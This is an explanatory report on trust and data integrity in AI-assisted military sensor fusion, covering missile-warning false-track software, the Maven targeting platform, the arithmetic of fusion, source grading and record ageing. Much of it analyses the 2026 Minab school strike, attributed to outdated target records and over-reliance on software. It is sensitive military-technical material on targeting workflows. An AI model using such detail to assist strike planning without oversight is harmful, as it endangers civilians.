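# Trust and data integrity in AI-assisted military sensor fusion and warning systems

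## How sensor data become a warning, and what data integrity means

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sources into one estimate of what is present and where. Armed forces use it to warn of missile attacks and to choose targets. Heat-sensing satellites, radars, drones, signal intercepts and written intelligence reports each cover part of a situation. Fusion software merges their data into a fused picture, the set of tracks, sites and alerts that operators and commanders see. A track is the running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity.

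Some of this software now uses machine learning, which means developers train it on past examples instead of writing out its rules. It can process more data than any staff could read. But it also introduces a new fault, wrong answers given with high confidence, in addition to older ones such as a misaligned radar, a late message or an outdated map. People who work from the fused picture rarely see the underlying data, and a faulty track looks the same on the screen as a sound one.

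### From detection to alert

When a missile launches, a satellite in the US Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) can detect the heat of its engine. The satellite records brightness across its field of view, and software flags spots that are brighter than the background by a set margin. A lower margin picks up dimmer rockets, but also more fires, sunlit clouds and electronic noise. Each detection consists of a time, a direction and a brightness. Because one satellite measures an object's direction but not its distance, locating the object requires a second line of sight or an assumption about where it started.

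Next, the software decides which track each measurement or report belongs to, a step called association. It predicts where each tracked object should be at the time of the new detection and compares that prediction with the measurement. The difference is called the innovation. A detection with a small innovation joins the track, and one that fits no track starts a new, tentative one. When two missiles fly close together, the software can assign their measurements to each other's tracks at this step.

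Tracking then updates the estimate of the object's position and velocity, along with the estimate's likely error. Classification compares the track's speed, altitude and other features with those of known objects and assigns an identity. If the identity and motion together meet a set rule, the system alerts an operator, who decides whether to pass the alert up the chain of command or dismiss it.

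Each step works on the output of the previous one. If association has merged two missiles into one track, the classifier receives one object, and no later step can count two. The chain ends before the judgment of whether a launch is a genuine threat. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) separates that judgment, which takes political and military context that the software may lack, from detecting the launch, which AI may do well. A test launch and an attack can produce the same track for the first minute or so.

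Machine learning can be used at any of these steps, and public accounts are often vague about which. According to its developer, SciTec (2025), new data-processing software for missile warning was accepted by the Space Force on 23 September 2025 as part of a ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). A SciTec executive quoted in SpaceWar claimed "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the new processing detects stealthier threats sooner. This is a developer's description of its own product, and it does not specify whether a learned model sets the detection margin, forms the tracks or only labels them. An assessor needs to know where learned models are used because each use requires a different test.

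### Software that sorts false tracks from real ones

A better-documented case occurs at the classification step. A false track is a track that corresponds to no real object, and missile warning produces many of them. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. On those figures, about five events a month are real. John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors yield more false tracks.

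Northrop Grumman's program for this problem is called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It won an internal Space Force competition in 2022 and had a budget of $5.4 million by late 2023. Developers trained it on archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false. In service, it would classify each new track as real or false using dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. Sodders reported that in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman's own *Ground Systems* puts the reduction at 70 percent.

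An 80 percent cut would leave roughly 240 false alarms per real event. That would save a lot of labour, but almost all the alarms the operator checked would still be false. The claim that no real events were lost matters more, but it is weaker than it sounds because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the study. If they were as rare as in daily operations, the 100,000 tracks included about 83 of them, and missing none of 83 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent. The developers may well have included many more real tracks, in which case the evidence is better. Either way, the tracks came from the past. Stengel acknowledged this limit, saying that developers have to add a new or modified weapon to the training scenarios when a country fields it.

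The published descriptions also differ on what happens to a track that the software rates as false. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which implies that the software removes some tracks from view. Stengel described software that marks a track as doubtful but still shows it to the operator. If the software hides tracks, operators never see a real missile that it wrongly rates as false. If it only marks them, operators can still catch the mistake, but they have as many tracks to look at as before, each with a software rating attached. Anyone assessing such a tool should find out whether it hides or marks tracks before looking at any accuracy figure.

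The present status of Northrop Grumman's software is unclear. The Space Force planned to accept it by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gave 2025 as the start of operational use. In November 2026, Agahi still described it only as a 2024 development project. The FORGE software that the Space Force accepted in September 2025 came from a different company, so its acceptance does not show that Northrop Grumman's software is running.

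### Warning pictures and targeting pictures

Commanders use a warning picture to judge whether an attack is under way. The objects in it move, its data go out of date within seconds, and the main dangers are a false alarm and a missed launch. A targeting picture is for judging what is at a particular place. Much of it covers buildings and installations, which stay in place for decades while their use changes. Its data may be years old with no visible sign of their age, and the main danger is an attack on something other than what the record describes.

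The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main example of a targeting picture. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, says its inputs include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds radar signals and electronic communications. This mixture matters for integrity because a radar measurement normally comes with a stated error, but a sentence in a report or an outline on a map usually doesn't, so fusion software has to assume one.

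DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration of the workflow in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A user selects something on the shared map with a few clicks, and it becomes a detection. The software then proposes courses of action, including which asset should strike, and the user picks one and sends it on for execution in the same system. Machine learning is therefore used both to recognise objects and to recommend what to do about them. Klare also reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model, was added to the platform in late 2024 to help generate and rank target lists, and that the Pentagon later barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

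Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Defense officials told Terrill's outlet that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a single target, but the total does show how many records people had to verify in four days.

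Maven's users include the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which is responsible for warning of attack on North America. A spokesperson for NORAD and Northern Command told DefenseScoop that the commands want to broaden their use of Maven for homeland defence. The same platform can therefore support both kinds of judgement, but a check that suits one may be useless for the other. For example, confirming that a data feed refreshes every second does not show whether a building is still a barracks.

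A former senior defense official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), called an operational-picture platform and a command-and-control platform "two fundamentally different things", because the latter could direct strikes, while the former only presents candidates for people to review. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* reports that the service adopted Maven after already deciding in March 2025 to acquire an AI-enabled system for battle management command and control.

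### What happens when two measurements become one

The basic arithmetic of fusion is a weighted average. Suppose that a tracking radar and a search radar both measure an object's position along one line. The tracking radar's errors have a variance of 100 square metres, a typical error of 10 metres. The search radar's variance is 400, a typical error of 20 metres. Call the variances A and B, and give the tracking radar the weight w:

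fused position = w × (tracking radar) + (1 − w) × (search radar)

If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the variance of the fused position is w²A + (1 − w)²B. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero yields the weight that makes this variance smallest:

w = B / (A + B) = 400 / 500 = 0.8

fused variance = AB / (A + B) = 40,000 / 500 = 80

So the tracking radar gets a weight of 0.8 and the search radar 0.2. The fused estimate has a variance of 80 square metres, or a typical error of about 9 metres, which is lower than either radar's alone. If the tracking radar reports 1,000 metres and the search radar 1,020, the fused position is 1,004 metres.

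If the tracking radar is off by 50 metres, perhaps because someone entered its antenna's direction wrongly after maintenance, it reports 1,050 and the fused position becomes 1,044. The result has moved by 0.8 × 50 = 40 metres, more than four times its typical error, but the stated variance is still 80. The fused variance depends only on A and B, not on the measured positions, so no disagreement between the radars, however large, can change it. Fusion gives more weight to a source rated as more accurate, so a fault in that source does more harm. The same 50-metre fault in the search radar would have moved the result by only 10 metres.

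The assumption of independence can also fail. In a common-cause failure, one fault corrupts several apparently separate sources at once. For example, if both radars take their position from the same faulty survey and it is out by 50 metres, both measurements and the fused position shift by 50 metres, while the radars still agree with each other. A milder failure occurs when the radars share part of their random error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the true variance of the weighted average is 112, which is higher than the tracking radar's alone, but the system still reports 80.

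The software updates a running track by the same rule, with the track's own prediction in place of one of the radars. This is the core of the Kalman filter, the standard method of tracking. If the prediction has a variance of 400 and the new measurement 100, the software moves the estimate 0.8 of the way from the prediction to the measurement. A measurement that is wrong by 50 metres therefore pulls a previously correct track 40 metres off. The next measurement from the same misaligned radar differs from the new prediction by only about 10 metres, so the radar appears to agree with the track even though it is still misaligned.

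### The parts of data integrity

Data integrity is the property that data are unaltered, correctly attributed, current, and accurate within their stated error. In computer security the word often covers the first part alone, so a supplier who promises "integrity" may mean no more than that nobody changed the file on its way. The parts are separable, and a record can pass most of them and fail one:

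| Part | What it requires | A record that fails on this part |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The content is what the source produced | A clerk retypes a position, rounds it and widens the stated error to match: still true, but no longer the original |
| Attributed | The named source is the real one | A sound measurement arrives under the name of a neighbouring radar |
| Current | The record still describes the world closely enough for its present use | A survey correctly described a building ten years ago; the building has since changed hands |
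| Accurate within stated error | Errors are as small, and as rare, as the record claims | A misaligned radar reports promptly under its own name, 50 metres off, with a stated error of 10 |

Cryptographic protection would not catch the misaligned radar's 50-metre error. A digital signature can establish who sent a message and that its content has not changed since, and the radar's incorrect data would pass both checks. An outdated survey, the typical fault in a targeting picture, can have grave consequences. Klare reports that a preliminary military assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, found that US intelligence maps did not show the site's conversion to civilian use.

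Attributing a measurement to the wrong sensor affects the fusion calculation even when the measurement itself is sound, because the software takes the variance and the corrections for position and direction from the named sensor's record. If a search-radar measurement is labeled as coming from the tracking radar, the software gives it a weight of 0.8, which is more than its accuracy justifies.

Accuracy within stated error is a claim about many measurements, so a single measurement can seldom refute it. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 metres, about a third of measurements will miss by more than 10 metres and about one in twenty by more than 20. One position that is 15 metres off is therefore almost no evidence against the stated error. A miss of 50 metres is strong evidence, because fewer than one in a million measurements should be that far off.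 But detecting either miss requires knowing the object's true position from another source, and warning systems seldom have that information.

### Trust, scores and reliability

"Trust" in a sensor or a system can mean three different things. Operator trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system. A source trust score is a number the fusion system computes for how far a sensor or track should be believed. Actual reliability is how often the source turns out to be right when its output is compared with the truth, as in the Pentagon tests that put Maven's object recognition at roughly 60 percent. Only actual reliability requires that comparison. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are a simple source trust score, which the software computed from stated variances without checking whether they were correct.

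A model's confidence score can differ greatly from its actual reliability. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, as Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in remarks that Military Times recalled in 2026. He attributed the problem to the wrong training data. Confidence of 90 percent implies odds of nine to one that an output is correct, while accuracy of 25 percent implies odds of one to three. Fusion software that accepted the model's confidence score as accurate would therefore have overstated the odds by a factor of 27 and carried that error into any result that combined the model's output with other data. The model lacked calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct outputs. Operators can also be poorly calibrated, relying on a source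 too much or too little for how often it is right. A high score on the screen may push them in either direction, depending on how reliable earlier scores were.

These distinctions matter for a current military purchase. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to offer fusion software for space and missile threats, with responses due by 24 September 2026. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for a tool that turns live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into confidence-scored alerts. These alerts may go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises, or into automated workflows. In automated workflows, no operator reviews the score before the action, so the decision to act depends on the score alone.

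DIU requires data to be available for display or query within five seconds of arrival, with two seconds as the objective. The software must handle a normal flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of about five gigabytes, some two hundred times as much. Because the time is measured from arrival, the requirement covers the speed of the software but not the age of the data, which would need a separate check. A satellite image that spent an hour in transit, or a site record last revised a decade ago, can still meet the two-second objective.

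On integrity, DIU requires outputs to come with transparent reasoning, confidence scores and provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. Companies must document their algorithms, models, and training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. DIU also wants high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects "in degraded data environments". This request is awkward because a calibrated score should usually fall when data degrade, and a company that keeps it high may have met the wording by giving up calibration. DIU lists a demonstrated ability to validate the model's performance against representative operational test cases as a feature that would set one bid apart from another, not as a requirement. The compulsory list includes a confidence score but no standard for how often an alert scored at 90 percent has to be right.

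## Checking where a record came from and how old it is

Much of a targeting picture comes from storage. An analyst may have written a site record years ago for some other purpose, and the planner who finds it today often can't ask how sure the analyst was. Before a stored record enters the fused picture, someone therefore has to decide whether to admit it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the source, meaning the person, unit or sensor that made the observation, and not the database that passed it on.
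2. Verify that nobody has altered the content since the source produced it.
3. Read the dates. There are at least three: when someone observed the site, when someone last judged what the observation meant, and when someone last edited the entry.
4. Look for contradicting records about the same site, including notes in systems outside the main database.
5. Accept the record, flag it, or send it for review.

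A flagged record stays in use with a warning attached, while a record under review is out of use until a named person has resolved the problem. The right choice depends on what the record is for. A planner who wants to know which roads lead to a port can work with a flagged record. The standard is higher for a strike, because the laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted. A strike based on a flagged record is hard to reconcile with that duty when a fresh satellite image would resolve the problem.

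### Signatures, hashes and bound labels

Software is good at checking whether a file has changed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256 function). Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A recipient with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can recompute the hash from the file and compare the two. An attacker who can replace both the file and the hash can defeat this check, so the hash must be protected too.

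A digital signature provides that protection. The source hashes the record and signs the hash with a private key that no one else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

But a valid signature doesn't make a statement true, so an analyst's mistaken entry passes the check just as the misaligned radar's data would. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign whatever they like. When a database operator signs records on export, the signature shows that a record came from that database, but not who first classified the site or on what evidence. And an old version's signature stays valid after the analyst issues a correction, so the recipient also has to check for a newer version.

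Ordinary processing can also invalidate a signature. If fusion software converts coordinates or changes the file format, the signature on the original no longer matches the converted copy. The usual remedy is to keep the signed original and log every conversion with the hashes of its input and output. An auditor can then work back from a symbol on the screen to the first observation. If the log stops at a database export, the auditor can't trace the exported data to its source.

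Metadata is information about a record, such as its source and date, and it helps only if it stays with the record. The NATO standard STANAG 4774 defines a common format for confidentiality labels, which record whose security policy applies, how secret the content is, and who else may see it. Another NATO standard, STANAG 4778, defines ways to bind metadata to data inside the file, in a wrapper around both, or in a separate file that points to the data. An implementer can add a signature that covers the label and content together, so that nobody can swap the label unnoticed.

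Neither standard establishes whether a record's content is correct. A STANAG 4774 label governs who may read a record, and any date in it may be when the label was created, which is easy to mistake for when the observation was made. A file can comply with both standards without recording the age of the evidence. An assessor should therefore find out which other metadata the system binds to the record, above all the observation date, the original source and any open flags. The assessor can test this by entering a flagged record into the first system and checking whether the flag is still attached when the record reaches the last one.

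### Grading the source and the statement

NATO forces grade reports from people with a two-part code known as the Admiralty system. A letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the analyst cannot judge. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Analysts grade the source and the information separately because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and an unreliable one can be right.

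Software developers can easily misread the ends of these scales. F and 6 mean that no judgment can be made, so a program that converts the letters to scores from five down to zero would wrongly rank a new, untested source below a known liar. Grade 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, and three agencies' reports are not independent if they all came from the same informant.

The larger problem is that people apply the grades inconsistently. In experiments with military officers and intelligence analysts, researchers have found that people tend to give matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they base both grades on a single judgement. People also attach widely different probabilities to the same grade. If one reader takes "probably true" to mean 60 percent and another takes it to mean 90, their odds are 1.5 to one and nine to one, which differ by a factor of six.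 Fusion software that needs a number has to adopt one person's interpretation.

A command can measure how consistently its own analysts grade reports. Suppose two analysts grade the same 100 reports without conferring and agree on 60. If each gave B to half the reports and C to the other half, they would have agreed on about 50 by chance. They therefore achieved only 10 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.2. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the analysts are right. To check that, someone has to count how many B2 reports later turned out to be true, and the software has to use that share instead of anyone's interpretation of the grade's wording.

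Grades also don't change by themselves as a report ages. A report that an analyst graded B2 in 2012 is still marked B2 today, although what it describes may no longer be there.

### Labels on AI-generated products

Language models add a new kind of record to the store. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven takes in output from models such as Claude, which scan and summarise documents. Each summary needs a label that gives the model and its version, the source documents, and the name of anyone who checked the summary against them.

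The most important entry is the date of the underlying documents. If a model summarises a ten-year-old report today, the file carries today's date, and software that uses the file date as the age of the information will treat old intelligence as new. It is safer to date a summary by the oldest document on which its main claim depends. Listing the underlying documents also helps prevent double counting, since two summaries of one report can look like two sources.

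A label does not show that the summary is accurate, and text without one may still be AI-generated. Missing provenance can also discredit genuine evidence. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that President Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at a bombed school in Iran might be "AI generated". A signature applied when a camera takes a picture would help answer such a claim, though it would show only which device took the picture, not what the scene meant.

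### How fast records go wrong

Reading a date is easy, but deciding what it implies requires a rate of change. Assume, purely for illustration, that 3 percent of sites change their use each year. Assume also that every record was right when an analyst wrote it, that nobody has updated it, and that no site changes back. After one year 97 percent of the records are still right, after two years 97 percent of that 97 percent, and so on. With an annual rate r and an age of t years:

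share wrong = 1 − (1 − r)^t

share wrong after seven years = 1 − 0.97^7 = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

So about 19 percent of seven-year-old records would be wrong. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Assumed share of sites changing use each year | Wrong after 1 year | After 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 3% | 19% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 40% | 64% |

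The same formula gives a maximum age for records. If 3 percent of records go out of date each year and a command will tolerate 5 percent being wrong, it must renew them within ln(0.95) / ln(0.97) = 1.7 years. To keep the share of wrong records to 1 percent, it must renew them about every four months. Even then, a list of 1,000 sites at the age limit would include about ten that had changed.

Staff can estimate how quickly records go out of date by drawing a random sample of old ones, obtaining new imagery of each site and counting the changes. If they rechecked 200 seven-year-old records and found 38 wrong, the true share would probably lie between 14 and 25 percent, which corresponds to an annual rate of roughly 2 to 4 percent. They should do this separately for each kind of site, because a missile silo is less likely to become a clinic than an office building at the edge of a growing town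 is. Some changes also matter less than others, since a barracks that becomes a depot is still a military site.

A review makes old records as reliable as new ones only if the reviewers find every change. At the assumed change rate of 3 percent a year, 808 of 1,000 seven-year-old records are right and 192 are wrong. If reviewers notice 70 percent of the changes, also an assumed figure, they remove 134 of the wrong records and pass 58. About 7 percent of the records they pass are then wrong, the same share as among unreviewed records a little over two years old, but all of them have a new review date. If the reviewers use old imagery, they cannot notice any change that came after it. The system should therefore calculate a record's age from the date of the newest evidence that someone examined.

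### The missed correction at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to that report and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

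US targeting records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The building had once belonged to the Guard's neighbouring base. According to Straight Arrow News, satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divided the school from the base. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.

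Bloomberg reported in June that at least one analyst had noticed the changes and entered remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019 (republished in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. A letter on Senator Tim Kaine's website describes the school as having "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

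A single note of this kind should be treated as strong evidence that a record is wrong. In the earlier example, 192 of the 1,000 seven-year-old records were wrong. If analysts leave a note about apparent changes at half of the sites that have changed and, by mistake, at 2 percent of those that haven't, they leave 96 correct notes and 16 mistaken ones. A record with a note is then wrong in 96 of 112 cases, or 86 percent, while a record without one is still wrong about 11 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, but under any similar assumptions a note is reason enough to stop and check the record, and the lack of one doesn't show that the record is correct.

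The decisive fault may have been an outdated classification rather than old imagery. According to The New York Times, as cited by Bloomberg, targeting officials were using imagery that had not been updated in seven years. That would date it to about 2019, when the walls and pitch were already in place. If so, the images on file probably already showed a school, and the older classification had stayed on the record despite the newer evidence. A rule that rejects old images would have stopped this record, but not a similar one with a recent image that nobody had used to reassess the site. Catching that kind of error requires comparing the date of the classification with the date of the image.

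### An ageing database and its delayed successor

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described its deficiencies as "long-standing" and found it unable to meet current needs. The DIA is responsible for both MIDB and its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which will automate more of the work. Both are now in use, but the changeover is years behind schedule. According to the non-public targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, authoritative targeting data still relies on MIDB. At least two other systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB.

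The military had dealt with outdated target records before. In the mid-2010s, some of its targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. In 2017, intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, which took more than a year even with satellites assigned to the job. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg, reported that planners had days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets before the war with Iran. They could not have updated the whole list in that time at the pace of the North Korea work. The realistic choices were to start earlier, strike fewer sites, or check the oldest records first.

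MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which name protected places such as schools and hospitals. Checking a proposed target against the no-strike list is a standard way to look for contradictions, but it works only if someone keeps the list up to date. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said that when he worked at the Pentagon it was well known that the list was out of date. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* quotes him as saying that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped the center's work on updating it. If nobody has recorded that a barracks is now a school, the building stays on the target list and is missing from the no-strike list, so comparing the two lists doesn't reveal the error.

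The DIA did not directly address Bloomberg's request for comment on these deficiencies. A spokesperson said its analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with the combatant commands.

### Warnings, reviewers and Maven

In July CNN reported, citing its sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to produce targets quickly at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the school strike.

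Two accounts of CNN's reporting describe these warnings differently. Straight Arrow News described warnings in the targeting systems that marked some records as outdated and in need of review, while Common Dreams described messages to senior officials. The difference matters for designing a remedy, because a general message that the Iran data are old does not help reviewers choose which of 1,000 records to check. With a flag on a single record, they know which one to check, and the system can block approval until someone clears the flag. Neither account establishes that the school's record had such a flag.

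Bloomberg's September investigation reported a different failure. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind potential targets. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract terms.

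If both sides are right, nobody had the job of catching old data inside Maven. Palantir did not regard it as its responsibility, and some users thought the software was doing it. A buyer can find this kind of gap before a war by planting a few records with known faults, such as an expired date or a contradicting note, and seeing who or what reports them.

CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts don't fully match, because commanders who had seen warnings about old data did not need Maven to flag it. Perhaps senior officers saw the warnings and the staff below them did not, or perhaps the warnings stayed in the databases when the records moved into Maven. The remedy for the first problem is a rule that every override needs a name and a written reason, and the remedy for the second is metadata that stay attached to the record. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right, so a careful designer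 would do both.

The later human checks did not help either. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours of staff work to several minutes, and the Minab site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Targets traditionally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through these stages, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's findings. If five reviewers each missed 30 percent of wrong classifications and worked independently, all five would miss only about 0.2 percent of them. But if all five took the classification from the same record and checked nothing else, they would miss every one, which is a common-cause failure among people instead of sensors.

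Some available checks might have been more independent. Under joint doctrine, commanders can choose to use target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable." Centcom did review its targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Bloomberg article.

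Albergotti describes another check. People normally look over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and if they see an anomaly, they can request software that compares satellite images for changes. Reviewers who see no anomaly don't request the comparison, even when it would reveal one they missed. Running it on every old record would avoid relying on reviewers to suspect a problem first, but would produce many irrelevant alerts about new sheds and parked trucks.

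Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Hegseth had cut civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unknown whether one would have raised doubts.

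### People, software and the weight of the evidence

Soon after the strike, several officials and former officials blamed people, not AI. Officials attributed it to "human error in wartime", according to a New York Times report quoted by Klare. Former military officials told Albergotti that analysts had missed the changes in the imagery or had failed to enter the school in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school, and Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

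This view is convincing about where the error began, since analysts classified the site years before Maven reached its present role and people left the correction out of MIDB. It explains less well why nobody caught the error in February 2026. Albergotti's sources spoke in March and were familiar with only some aspects of the campaign, whereas Bloomberg's later sources took part in the investigation and listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Albergotti's claim about what AI would have noticed is also untested. A system with access to a search engine could have found the school, but the military would have had to design it to search, even for a target that everyone already considered settled.

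Accounts also differ on how the school came to be on the list. Klare wrote, citing Centcom's preliminary assessment, that it had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's sources thought the compound probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. According to Bloomberg, the old classification was entered into Maven along with other potential targets, and Maven returned it as a recommendation. Software that only ranks existing entries can still do harm, because people may mistake a high rank for new evidence supporting an entry that nobody has rechecked.

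*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials made a similar argument about the war as a whole in November, saying that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Performing as programmed is a weak defence if the systems were not programmed to check how old a record was. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The Decoder reported that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, held the command responsible for verifying its intelligence and said there was no excuse for failing to do so. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts.

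Almost all of this rests on unnamed officials. The number of articles makes the evidence look broader than it is, for the same reason that three agencies with one informant do not amount to three sources. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with findings that came from Bloomberg, The New Indian Express retells Bloomberg, and both Straight Arrow News and Common Dreams retell CNN. Traced to their origins, the main claims stand as follows:

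| Claim | Where it originated | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Centcom used outdated DIA data | The New York Times and CNN, March | Unnamed people briefed on preliminary findings |
| An analyst's 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool | Bloomberg, June, in the Los Angeles Times | Unnamed people familiar with the matter; a US official told Associated Press of a similar missed identification |
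| Commanders bypassed out-of-date warnings | CNN, July, restated by Cohen | Three unnamed sources, two of them for the motive |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Bloomberg, September, in the Los Angeles Times | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation |
| The no-strike list was out of date | Associated Press | Wes Bryant, on the record |
| The school was visibly separate from the base | Commercial satellite images | Anyone can check |

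The newsrooms may also have spoken to some of the same people, but readers cannot tell whether they did. The change to the site itself has the strongest support because it does not depend on anyone's account.

The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, but it remains unpublished. An officer from outside Centcom submitted an initial version in April, according to lawmakers whom Cohen cites. Centcom then held it, and a US official said that the failures went back years and needed further examination. As of early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike either. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a prominent strike, while the US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended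 to wait until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way. The elections took place on 3 November, and on 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news item that draws partly on The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

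### Changes since the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Centcom has added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. In late June the Pentagon also introduced an effort to use AI agents for similar purposes. Targeting experts had suggested automatically comparing target data with public sites such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch.

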